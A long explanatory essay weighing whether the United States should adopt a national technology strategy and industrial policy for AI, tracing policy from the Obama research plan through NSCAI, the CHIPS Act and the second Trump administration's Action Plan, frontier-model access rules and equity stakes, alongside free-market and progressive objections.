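# Should the United States adopt a national technology strategy and industrial policy for AI?

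## What is being proposed, and what US policy on AI has been

A national technology strategy is a government-wide plan that names priority technologies and coordinates research, incentives, export controls, talent and alliances around them. The campaign for a US strategy centred on artificial intelligence began in March 2021. That month the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body created by Congress, called for a White House council to write such a plan and for heavy public spending to stay ahead of China. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run its staff, then founded a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue the campaign.

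The proposal raises three questions. The first is whether the White House should have a body to coordinate technology policy across departments, such as the Technology Competitiveness Council that NSCAI proposed under the Vice President. The second is whether the government should commit itself to a written strategy. The third is whether it should direct public money to chosen industries or firms.

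Someone can support the council and the plan but oppose subsidies. A council could work on removing rules, and a plan could consist of visas, permits and research grants. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues along these lines in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. It says a small office tracking AI's demand for computing power could have foreseen the energy shortage years earlier, so deregulation could have started sooner. A government can also buy shares in a company, as the second Trump administration has done, whether or not a plan calls for it.

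Industrial policy is government action meant to shift investment towards chosen industries, technologies or firms. The standard recent example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act), under which the government subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the US. The usual justification is market failure, in which private firms invest less in something than its value to the country warrants. A chipmaker choosing between Arizona and Taiwan, for example, will compare wages, building costs and taxes, but it has little reason to count the losses a blockade of Taiwan would cause at other companies' factories, so it may build less in Arizona than the country would want. Critics use the phrase "picking winners" to describe officials, rather than markets, choosing which firms or technologies get capital, as the Commerce Department would if it gave a grant to one chipmaker and turned down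 its rival.

The narrower the support, the more officials have to judge which firms will succeed. Money for basic research, visas for skilled engineers and quicker building permits help any firm able to use them, so officials don't need to choose among firms. To give a grant to one chipmaker, they have to know or guess that it will succeed. A tax credit open to every chip plant falls in between, since it favours one industry but leaves the firms to compete within it.

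### From research plans to subsidies

Federal AI policy began with research. Large sums for particular industries came later, under Joe Biden.

| Administration | Main document | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan (2016) | Priorities for federal research |
| Trump, first term | Executive order on American leadership in AI (2019); National AI Initiative Act (law from January 2021) | Research coordination and voluntary standards |
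| Biden | CHIPS Act (2022); Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Chip subsidies, export controls, reporting duties for AI developers |
| Trump, second term | AI Action Plan (2025); order on frontier models (2026) | Faster permits, federal land, export promotion, case-by-case controls on models |

The Obama plan set out what kinds of AI research agencies should fund. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to favour AI in their research budgets and to open more data and computing power to researchers. Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge of coordination, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). It also directed the National Science Foundation to fund AI research and education, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology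 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. The government therefore already had a coordinator, concerned mainly with research, when NSCAI proposed its council two months later.

Biden's national security adviser gave the reasoning for the turn to industrial policy in April 2023, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, called for a new consensus to replace the old "Washington consensus", the programme of free trade, privatisation and light regulation that American officials had promoted since around 1990. He rejected four of its assumptions:

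- that markets always allocate capital productively;
- that all growth is equally good, whichever sector it comes from;
- that economic integration makes countries more open and cooperative;
- that the gains from trade spread widely within a country.

He cited the strategic supply chains that had moved overseas as evidence against the first, and China's military expansion and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence against the third.

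In their place he offered a test for public investment. A sector qualifies if it is foundational to economic growth and strategically important for national security, and if private industry alone "isn't poised to make the investments needed". Sullivan insisted that this meant drawing in private money and "not picking winners and losers". He also said the approach had a long American tradition, from the Pentagon research agency DARPA and the internet to NASA and commercial satellites. Semiconductors clearly qualified, since the US made only about 10 percent of the world's supply. To show that the approach was already working, he cited a *Financial Times* finding that large investments in semiconductor and clean-energy production had risen 20-fold since 2019. This is more limited evidence, because it measures investment and not whether the factories will be profitable.

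Sullivan's test is also for choosing sectors and doesn't determine which firms get the money. But only a handful of companies can build advanced chip factories, so choosing that sector comes close to choosing the firm. In the speech, he mostly discussed AI as a reason to want chips. On China, he defended what he called a "small yard and high fence", meaning tight export controls on a narrow set of technologies.

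The Biden administration relied on rules for AI developers. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### The second Trump administration

The replacement was the AI Action Plan of July 2025. OSTP led the drafting, after the White House received more than 10,000 public comments. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and its recommendations range from automated laboratories and job training to stricter enforcement of chip export controls. By the definition above, this is a national technology strategy for a single technology, with OSTP as its coordinator. In August 2026 the administration added a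 broader National Security Science and Technology Strategy. The current debate about a council and a plan is therefore about how much authority they should have, how permanent they should be, and how far beyond AI they should extend.

Much of the programme is deregulation. In December 2025 Trump set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, with federal grants as leverage, and a month later the Justice Department formed a task force to fight such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override some state AI laws and not to create a new federal AI regulator. It also asked for faster permits for data centres, including those that generate power on site, and for households to be protected from higher electricity bills caused by their construction.

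On infrastructure, federal policy both removes obstacles and offers support. Another order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres and to open federal land to them. According to the House Science Committee, it also provides for financial support to data-centre projects that draw more than 100 megawatts or have $500 million from their main sponsor. Quicker permits help the industry broadly, but public finance for the largest projects is industrial policy, and few companies can build on that scale.

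The results so far are mostly preparatory. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of public evidence up to 27 August 2026, found two data-centre projects, in Richmond and Ohio, using the federal fast-track permitting process. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible federal sites before the plan came out, and has since chosen four for a first round. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, a contractor was still negotiating a lease. The department had also offered about $1.9 billion for transmission line upgrades, and the federal energy regulator had ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large power users. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres, delivered megawatts or measurable cut in waiting times that it could credit to the plan. It blames the general difficulty of building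 in America more than the administration. That is fair after thirteen months, though removing that difficulty was one of the plan's main promises.

Export promotion is more openly selective. Under a third July 2025 order, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete American AI package of chips, data, models, security and applications. The department had received 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and picked a first group of 33 in November. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the chosen groups get diplomatic backing, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which Trump made the government's preferred term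 for AI in September, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).) The program supports many groups rather than one champion, but officials decide who gets the faster reviews, and Stan adds that the administration reportedly plans to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as "AI national champions".

### Access to models before release

The clearest break with deregulation came in June 2026 and concerned frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Trump had already pulled one version of an order amid worries that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). He signed another, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under this order, the director of the National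 Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", drawing on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Much of the press reported this as 30 days before public release, which may come later. One clause states that this section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The trade site PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) noted that the scheme closely follows the compulsory one Trump had revoked 17 months earlier.

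Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders have had little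 to check its account against because the directive gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term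 default".

The White House had said that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, in a post quoted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, from the law firm King & Spalding. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, both describe de facto licensing. They seem to be right, because a company that has watched Commerce take a rival's product off the market, then allow it back in exchange for promises about future models, has little freedom to decline.

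The system's scope is harder to establish. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers. In early November, officials declined to produce key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

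The June controls also worked against the export programme. A foreign government has less reason to build on American models if Washington can withdraw them overnight, and some European lawmakers were soon talking of a "kill switch". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. The November selections suggest he overstated this, but the two policies do conflict. It was also unclear who was responsible for reconciling them. Axios found that responsibility for AI policy in June was spread among Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, the National Economic Council and the National Cyber Director, and that Bessent and the cyber director disagreed about how much the Treasury should be involved.

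### How much of the Action Plan has happened

The Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete by late August 2026, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources, and some of that work may be secret. Publishing an administrative document could be enough for a recommendation to count as complete.

A national pool of computing power for researchers, which began as a pilot under Biden, has served more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The Labor Department has announced about $50 million in retraining grants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre for AI models, has published evaluations of several Chinese systems, though the audit found no public record of how agencies use these evaluations. Agencies have not created the market in computing power that the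 plan proposed, or begun new government-wide enforcement of checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The Wilson Center judged that progress was weakest on recommendations that depended on construction, money from Congress, sustained coordination between agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. What the administration has built may also not last. The America First Policy Institute, which broadly supports the plan, complains that CAISI lacks a statutory basis and adequate funding, and wants Congress to provide both so that the centre can survive a change of government. The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025, after the last change of government, Lutnick renamed it and rewrote its duties.

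## The case for a government-led strategy

NSCAI's argument begins with China. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the chapter of its final report that proposes the council, put the US ahead in AI but gave China a reasonable chance of overtaking it within ten years. Chinese ministries, universities and companies were working to official AI plans, and the commission expected whoever led in AI to gain an advantage in weapons, related technologies and the wider economy. It was worried that a one-party government hostile to American interests would control the results, rather than about good Chinese engineering in itself.

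The commission believed that Washington had nobody to weigh the whole problem. On chip export controls, for example, security officials want to keep the chips from China's army, while economic officials worry that American chipmakers will lose the sales that pay for their research. The National Security Council handles the first concern and the National Economic Council the second. OSTP has the scientific expertise, and the Office of Management and Budget controls the money. Only the President or Vice President can settle a disagreement among them, which leaves "endless room for gadflies to run the gaps" and lobby the President directly. The confusion over who ran AI policy in June 2026 fits this description well. But OSTP had coordinated the AI Action Plan only a year earlier, so naming a coordinator had not been enough to prevent it.

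NSCAI also doubted that markets would provide a safe supply of chips. Schmidt and vice chair Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, pointed out in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and a blockade would cost far more. Since chipmakers don't bear those losses, the commission wanted the government to help pay for plants in the United States.

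Its other example was computing power. Cutting-edge AI research had become so expensive that few outside large technology companies and elite universities could do it, a gap known as the "compute divide". NSCAI argued in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) that this gap steers research towards the narrow, applied work that big firms prefer. Unequal access alone isn't a market failure, but it becomes one if the researchers who miss out would have produced knowledge that benefits everyone but that no company could charge for.

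### How the council would work

NSCAI drafted an executive order to create a council chaired by the Vice President. Its 16 named members would include the secretaries of state, defense, the treasury, commerce and energy, the budget director and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would head the council's staff and run it day to day. Up to 16 people from outside the federal government would sit on an advisory committee, which would end after two years unless the President extended it.

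The council would have to submit a National Technology Strategy to the President within a year and every year after that, each with nine required elements. The council would also "synchronize budgets and strategies" in consultation with the budget director, so that spending followed the plan.

This budget power is the most important one in the draft, but it is weak. Under the order, the council could not interfere with the departments' existing lines of authority, and the budget office would keep all its functions. On matters that mainly concerned security, the council would have to work with the National Security Council through one of its deputies. If the Energy Department refused to move money, the council could do little except take the dispute to the President, so its influence would depend on how far the President backed the Vice President.

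### The money

The commission asked for large sums:

- about $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing in the US;
- $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people;
- $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, up from about $1 billion in 2020;
- $20 billion a year, also by 2026, for a National Technology Foundation that would turn laboratory results in AI and seven other fields into working technology.

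These figures overlap, since some of the AI research money would pass through the foundation. They are also hard to reconcile, because if spending doubles each year to reach $32 billion in 2026, it would be $16 billion in 2025, and those two years alone would cost $48 billion. Schmidt and Work called their $40 billion a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years.

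The commission denied that it wanted a state-directed economy or a five-year plan, and said it wanted to restore a balance among government, industry and universities. The denial is fair to the report as a whole, because most of the money would have gone to research, but the chip money was plainly industrial policy. Schmidt and Work wrote more bluntly that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy" or fear of deficits. They recalled that Eisenhower had committed $10 billion to the interstate highways in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money. The comparison suits research and shared computing better than chips, since any driver can use a highway.

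Some commissioners also worked for companies with an interest in the outcome. Defense One (2021) noted that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business all had people on the 15-member commission. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said he had abstained from work on the recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. Companies that sell cloud computing would still have gained from much of the research spending.

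### What Congress did

Congress provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing incentives in the CHIPS Act, slightly more than NSCAI had suggested, but it did not create the council. In June 2022 Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced *Technology Competitiveness Council* (2022) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill copied the membership and the nine elements from NSCAI's draft and would have made the council permanent in law. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, AIP's *Technology Competitiveness Council*, records nothing after the bill's introduction. Bacon also tried to attach the council to that year's defence bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022), but failed.

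In *The American Technology Leadership Act*, Senators Bennet, Sasse and Warner made a smaller proposal, an Office of Global Competition Analysis to measure how the US compared with rivals in key technologies. Bennet and Warner introduced a similar bill in June 2023 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. According to *Bennet, Young, Warner Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2023), intelligence and civilian agencies hold different kinds of information, so nobody had seen the full picture on 5G or semiconductors. Bajraktari endorsed the bill. The office would only have advised on policy, but the proposal stalled too.

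Federal AI research had support in Congress, but its funding stayed far below NSCAI's target. In May 2024 four senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, endorsed the $32 billion target in a roadmap for AI policy. That December the House's AI task force credited American leadership largely to decades of consistent federal research spending, but neither document could appropriate money. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts non-defence spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of what NSCAI's path required for that year. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, found that federal AI research funding had stayed near that level for four years.

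Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024. CSIS argues that private money can't replace public money, because companies concentrate on late-stage work and underinvest in research whose benefits spread to others. Its examples include cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs). This is a good argument for public research, but it doesn't show that the right amount is $32 billion, a figure NSCAI got by doubling a baseline five times.

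The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the national pool of computing power for researchers, has fared better. NSCAI asked for only $30 million a year to start it. Congress had already ordered a feasibility study in the National AI Initiative Act. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) warned in its roadmap that unequal access was narrowing the range of ideas in the field. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in 2024. NSF now describes NAIRR as a "scalable national infrastructure", though the House Science Committee still called it a pilot in January 2026.

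### The August 2026 strategy

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) is the closest the government has come to NSCAI's yearly plan. OSTP wrote it because the CHIPS Act requires such a document after each new National Security Strategy. The 2026 document is the first published under its title since 1995, according to Willrich (2026) in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*.

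| Element in NSCAI's draft order | What the 2026 strategy offers |
|---|---|
| Assessment of government efforts to keep the lead | Little beyond praise for Trump's first-term research-security rules |
| Review of existing policy and long-range goals | Goals and a list of current orders, with no systematic review |
| Technology trends and US standing against rivals | A page of general trends, with no comparison by sector |
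| Sectors critical to long-term leadership | 14 technology areas, matched to military and homeland needs |
| Incentives for innovation and high-cost sectors | Prizes, faster contracts and partnerships, with no subsidy programme |
| Export controls, investment screening, counterintelligence | Detailed treatment of all three |
| Research priorities and funding for gaps | Priorities and a rule for spending, with no sums |
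| Talent programmes | School science, apprenticeships, federal hiring, recruitment of top foreign experts |
| International partnerships | Technology agreements with allies, shared research security and standards work |

The strategy is strongest on protecting American technology and weakest on measuring it, which is a serious gap because NSCAI wanted a plan partly to find out where the US was falling behind. The strategy also covers national security more than the wider economy. Its 14 areas range from AI and chips to nuclear energy, biotechnology and space, so agencies with limited budgets still have to choose among them.

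The strategy's spending rule resembles the market-failure argument. Under it, agencies should spend most where private investors have little incentive to, and in most cases leave later-stage development to companies. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), a separate memo by the heads of OSTP and the budget office, sets budget priorities. OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate more detailed plans for each technology, but the trade publication MeriTalk notes that the strategy gives no deadline for them.

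### What SCSP added

SCSP had proposed such plans several years earlier, along with a method for choosing the technologies. Its *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* argues that the US almost missed the importance of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody in government had the job of spotting them. It proposes "horizon scanning", which means constantly monitoring new technologies and what rivals are doing with them. Volunteers from investment banks, universities, think tanks and venture capital funds would pass what they learned to a central office.

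The office would then ask how much a technology could change the economy and national security, how strong rivals are in it, and what American and allied companies need in order to compete. SCSP sets no threshold for the answers and leaves policymakers to judge them in light of the circumstances at the time. That is realistic, but it means the method gives officials no rule for deciding which technologies to leave out.

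For each technology they chose, officials would write an action plan. They would trace the technical steps from today's prototype to a product in wide use, then look for other obstacles, such as regulation, a shortage of skilled workers or a missing supplier. Sometimes limited government action would be enough. SCSP cites DARPA's 2004 contest for driverless vehicles, which helped start today's industry. SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) responds to the breakdown of Moore's Law, the expectation that available computing power would double every two years. In 2025, SCSP's commission on fusion energy asked for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion.

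SCSP also calls for a broader "techno-industrial strategy" covering factories, finance, trade and workers. An interim report from its economy panel says the strategy should spread technology through the economy and fill gaps in national security. SCSP's *Catalyze Enduring Economic Advantage in the AI Era* supports the case by citing the rise in China's share of world output in advanced industries, from 3 percent in 1998 to 25 percent in 2020. It suggests a national goal of 1,000 "intelligent factories" and public funds that would take on some of the risk for private investors. Officials running such funds would have to judge individual companies, so the proposal goes well beyond research policy.

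The same document calls for a White House lead on economic security, who would write another national strategy, and suggests a White House office for advanced manufacturing. If a president created both as well as a technology council, there would be three new coordinators, which is an odd way to fix scattered responsibility.

### Allies with different reasons

Robert Atkinson, who advised SCSP's economy panel, founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Establish a National Competitiveness Council* (2024) proposes a White House body like NSCAI's, with analysts who understand particular firms and industries. More broadly, Atkinson argues that losing what he calls "national power industries", such as chips, aerospace and machinery, would weaken the US military or expose the country to Chinese pressure. He says China subsidises these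 industries for the power they bring and will accept losses that no private company could bear, so even a well-run American firm can go under. Once its suppliers and skilled workers have gone, higher prices won't quickly bring them back. AI is only one of many concerns in this argument, which does not justify protecting industries such as furniture or toys.

National conservatives, who want government to protect domestic industry and the communities that depend on it, often support similar policies. American Compass, the think tank that Oren Cass founded in 2020, argues that markets don't account for where production happens or whether a worker without a degree can support a family. It presents industrial policy as a return to the tariffs and public works of Alexander Hamilton and Henry Clay. Marco Rubio made similar arguments in the Senate before he became secretary of state.

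These reasons can lead to different judgments of the same project. ITIF could count a highly automated chip plant as a success because the country would have the chips, but the plant would employ few of the workers Cass has in mind. Supporters also disagree about immigration. NSCAI wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards and give one to every AI PhD graduate from an accredited American university, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, while many national conservatives want to reduce skilled immigration. Some also distrust AI itself. Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that the AI revolution was working against the working man.

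### A race to invent AI, or to use it

Supporters also disagree about what the US should try to win. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project top priority with suppliers. The proposal makes most sense if the first country to succeed gains a lead that others can't close.

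Schmidt had told Americans in 2021 that they must win the AI competition, but he thought this kind of race was dangerous. In 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would try to stop the US from building something that could leave China defenceless. China could hack the project or, in the extreme, attack its data centres, and the US could do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

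The comparison Schmidt and his co-authors make with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. China would have to know that an American project was close to success, and a copy of the model stored elsewhere could survive an attack. But the original Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Although Schmidt and his co-authors rejected the race the commission called for, they still supported an industrial policy to make more AI chips in the US.

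In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that when a technology has uses almost everywhere, the country that gains most is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy, not necessarily the one that develops it first. One of his cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in new chemical industries such as synthetic dyes but the US became the leading economic power. Ding credits the American use of machine tools that made interchangeable metal parts. Manufacturers used these tools first for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to work with them. For AI, this suggests prioritizing technical education, common standards and help for small firms. SCSP cites an earlier version of Ding's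 work in arguing that leadership comes from the ability to put inventions into wide use.

The US also had a vast home market and plenty of coal, iron and oil, so machine tools may deserve less of the credit than Ding gives them. His theory is about economic growth over decades, while NSCAI also worried about war, in which a single invention can matter a great deal. Shortly before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When the British blockade cut off nitrate from Chile, that process helped Germany keep making explosives.

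## The objections from free-market and progressive critics

Free-market critics think the government shouldn't be choosing which technologies and workers to favour, while NSCAI's supporters disagree only about which ones it should choose. Many of the recent objections come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Scott Lincicome directs the trade centre, Jennifer Huddleston is a senior fellow and Tad DeHaven is a policy analyst. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, takes a similar view. In 2026 the Cato writers wrote mostly about the shares the federal government had acquired in more than 20 companies, and much less about councils and plans.

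### The free-market case

A new technology's early leaders often don't last. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) compares AI today with the internet in 1996. In 1998 *Fortune* explained how Yahoo had won the search wars, and in 2007 the *Guardian* asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. If Washington had bought a stake in either company as a national champion, the government would have had a reason to protect its investment from Google or Facebook. Officials in 1996 also couldn't have known what people would use the internet for. Huddleston and DeHaven quote Thierer, who attributes American leadership to policies that encouraged entrepreneurs and openness to change.

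Supporters can reply that officials often don't need to predict which company will win. Taiwan's location was enough to show the danger of relying on it for most advanced chips. The internet began as a Pentagon research project. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, adds that the chip market was never free, because Taiwan's government gave TSMC, the dominant company, massive support from the start. TSMC is good evidence that a government can back a winner, but it doesn't show how often governments succeed. The free-market argument is therefore strong against buying shares in one AI company and weaker against a tax credit open to all chip plants. It hardly applies to a council that looks for dangerous dependence on a single supplier, but it applies more to a written strategy, because someone has to choose which technologies to include.

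The Cato writers also object to the government owning part of AI companies that it already regulates and buys from. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the share price, and a purchasing office might favour a company in which the government had invested. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, compares this to referees in the NBA Finals having a financial stake in the teams. A similar conflict has arisen in defence. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*, notes that the Pentagon put $1 billion into the missile business of L3Harris, which regularly bids for Pentagon contracts.

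The best answer is for Congress to put any shares in a separate fund, with managers who don't answer to the regulators or the purchasing offices. That could work for missiles but would be harder for AI, since a decision to hold back one model can change the value of the whole company. Ending government shareholdings wouldn't remove the problem either. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product, and the Pentagon did that without owning any Anthropic shares.

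A coordinating council doesn't create this conflict of interest and might expose it. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss how the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and a federal development bank have all been taking stakes. Patterson complains that no person or agency is accountable for the overall strategy. Someone who dislikes the purchases could still want a council to keep track of them.

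Another objection is that companies start competing for officials' approval instead of for customers. Lincicome quotes an executive at the investment bank Jefferies, who said that any analysis of a business now has to include its "political relationship with the state". An investment group has filed to launch a fund that would copy the government's holdings. Money that goes to a company because Washington owns part of it is not available to a better competitor. Lincicome also cites a 2024 study of the 2009 stimulus, which found that politically connected firms were more likely to win grants and created fewer jobs.

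His clearest example is U.S. Steel, in which the government holds a "golden share" that lets the President veto certain company decisions. In September 2025 the company announced it would halt operations at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive to say the President wouldn't allow it, and the plant's old blast furnaces are running again. Huddleston and DeHaven's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (2026) predicts similar pressure in AI, where start-ups would have to hire lobbyists and cultivate officials before they could compete.

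NSCAI answers that lobbyists succeed because authority is scattered. A single council with a published strategy would give them fewer officials to play off against each other, and outsiders could check each award against the plan. This is plausible for research budgets, but a council that also steered billions of dollars to companies would attract intense lobbying. The lobbying objection is the free-market argument that applies most directly to the council. General rules would help more than a new body, because a company that qualifies automatically for a tax credit has less need for influence in the White House.

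DeHaven worries most about who will hold these powers next. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren tried to amend the CHIPS Act so that subsidised companies would give the government shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later) or senior debt. The amendment failed, but three years later the Trump administration used CHIPS money to get a stake in Intel. Sanders cites Trump's 2025 order for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to support his own plan for AI companies. DeHaven thinks that Republicans who tolerated Trump's purchases have lost their best argument against Sanders's plan.

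Governments sometimes give up such powers. Patterson points out that Washington sold its shares in the insurer AIG and in General Motors within about five years of the 2008 crisis. Lincicome replies that officials planned those exits from the beginning, whereas the recent stakes have no end date. Supporters could accept his point and ask Congress to set an end date. The worry hardly applies to a council, because a new president can ignore it.

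### What these critics would do instead

Huddleston and DeHaven would first ask which harms are covered by existing laws, such as those on fraud, civil rights and cybersecurity, and act only on specific harms that remain. They want to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules, teach people more about AI, and limit how the government itself uses data and AI. They also want Congress to reject federal shareholdings and to stop agencies from using procurement, export controls or informal pressure to pick winners. They would still let agencies and companies agree on transparent, voluntary safety frameworks.

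For data centres, they want faster permits, better choice of sites, more power generation and a more flexible grid. Travis Fisher, a Cato colleague, has proposed "consumer-regulated electricity", which would let large users finance their own private power grids so that households wouldn't have to share the cost.

Much of this would fit inside a national strategy. The AI Action Plan already promises faster permits, which require several agencies to work together. The remaining disagreement is over market failure, because faster permits give a chipmaker no new reason to consider the losses a blockade would cause other companies.

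Lincicome believes private money will fill more of these gaps than supporters expect. He points to a record $600 million of venture capital for American critical-mineral start-ups in a year, and to a Tesla lithium refinery in Texas that began operating about two years after construction started. Both examples are encouraging, but he also complains that investors have been chasing the government's favourite companies, which may explain some of the $600 million.

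### Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026 the dispute over government shareholdings reached the AI companies. Sanders announced his plan at the start of the month, and a few days later Trump surprised technology executives by praising the idea of a small public stake. He told reporters it would be "almost" a partnership with the American public, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), but offered few details. A few days after that, he said the public would become "very rich", though the executives he planned to meet reportedly had not yet received invitations (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*, 2026).

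Trump's advisers had at least discussed where the shares would go. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI czar, opposed government stakes altogether and warned against nationalisation.

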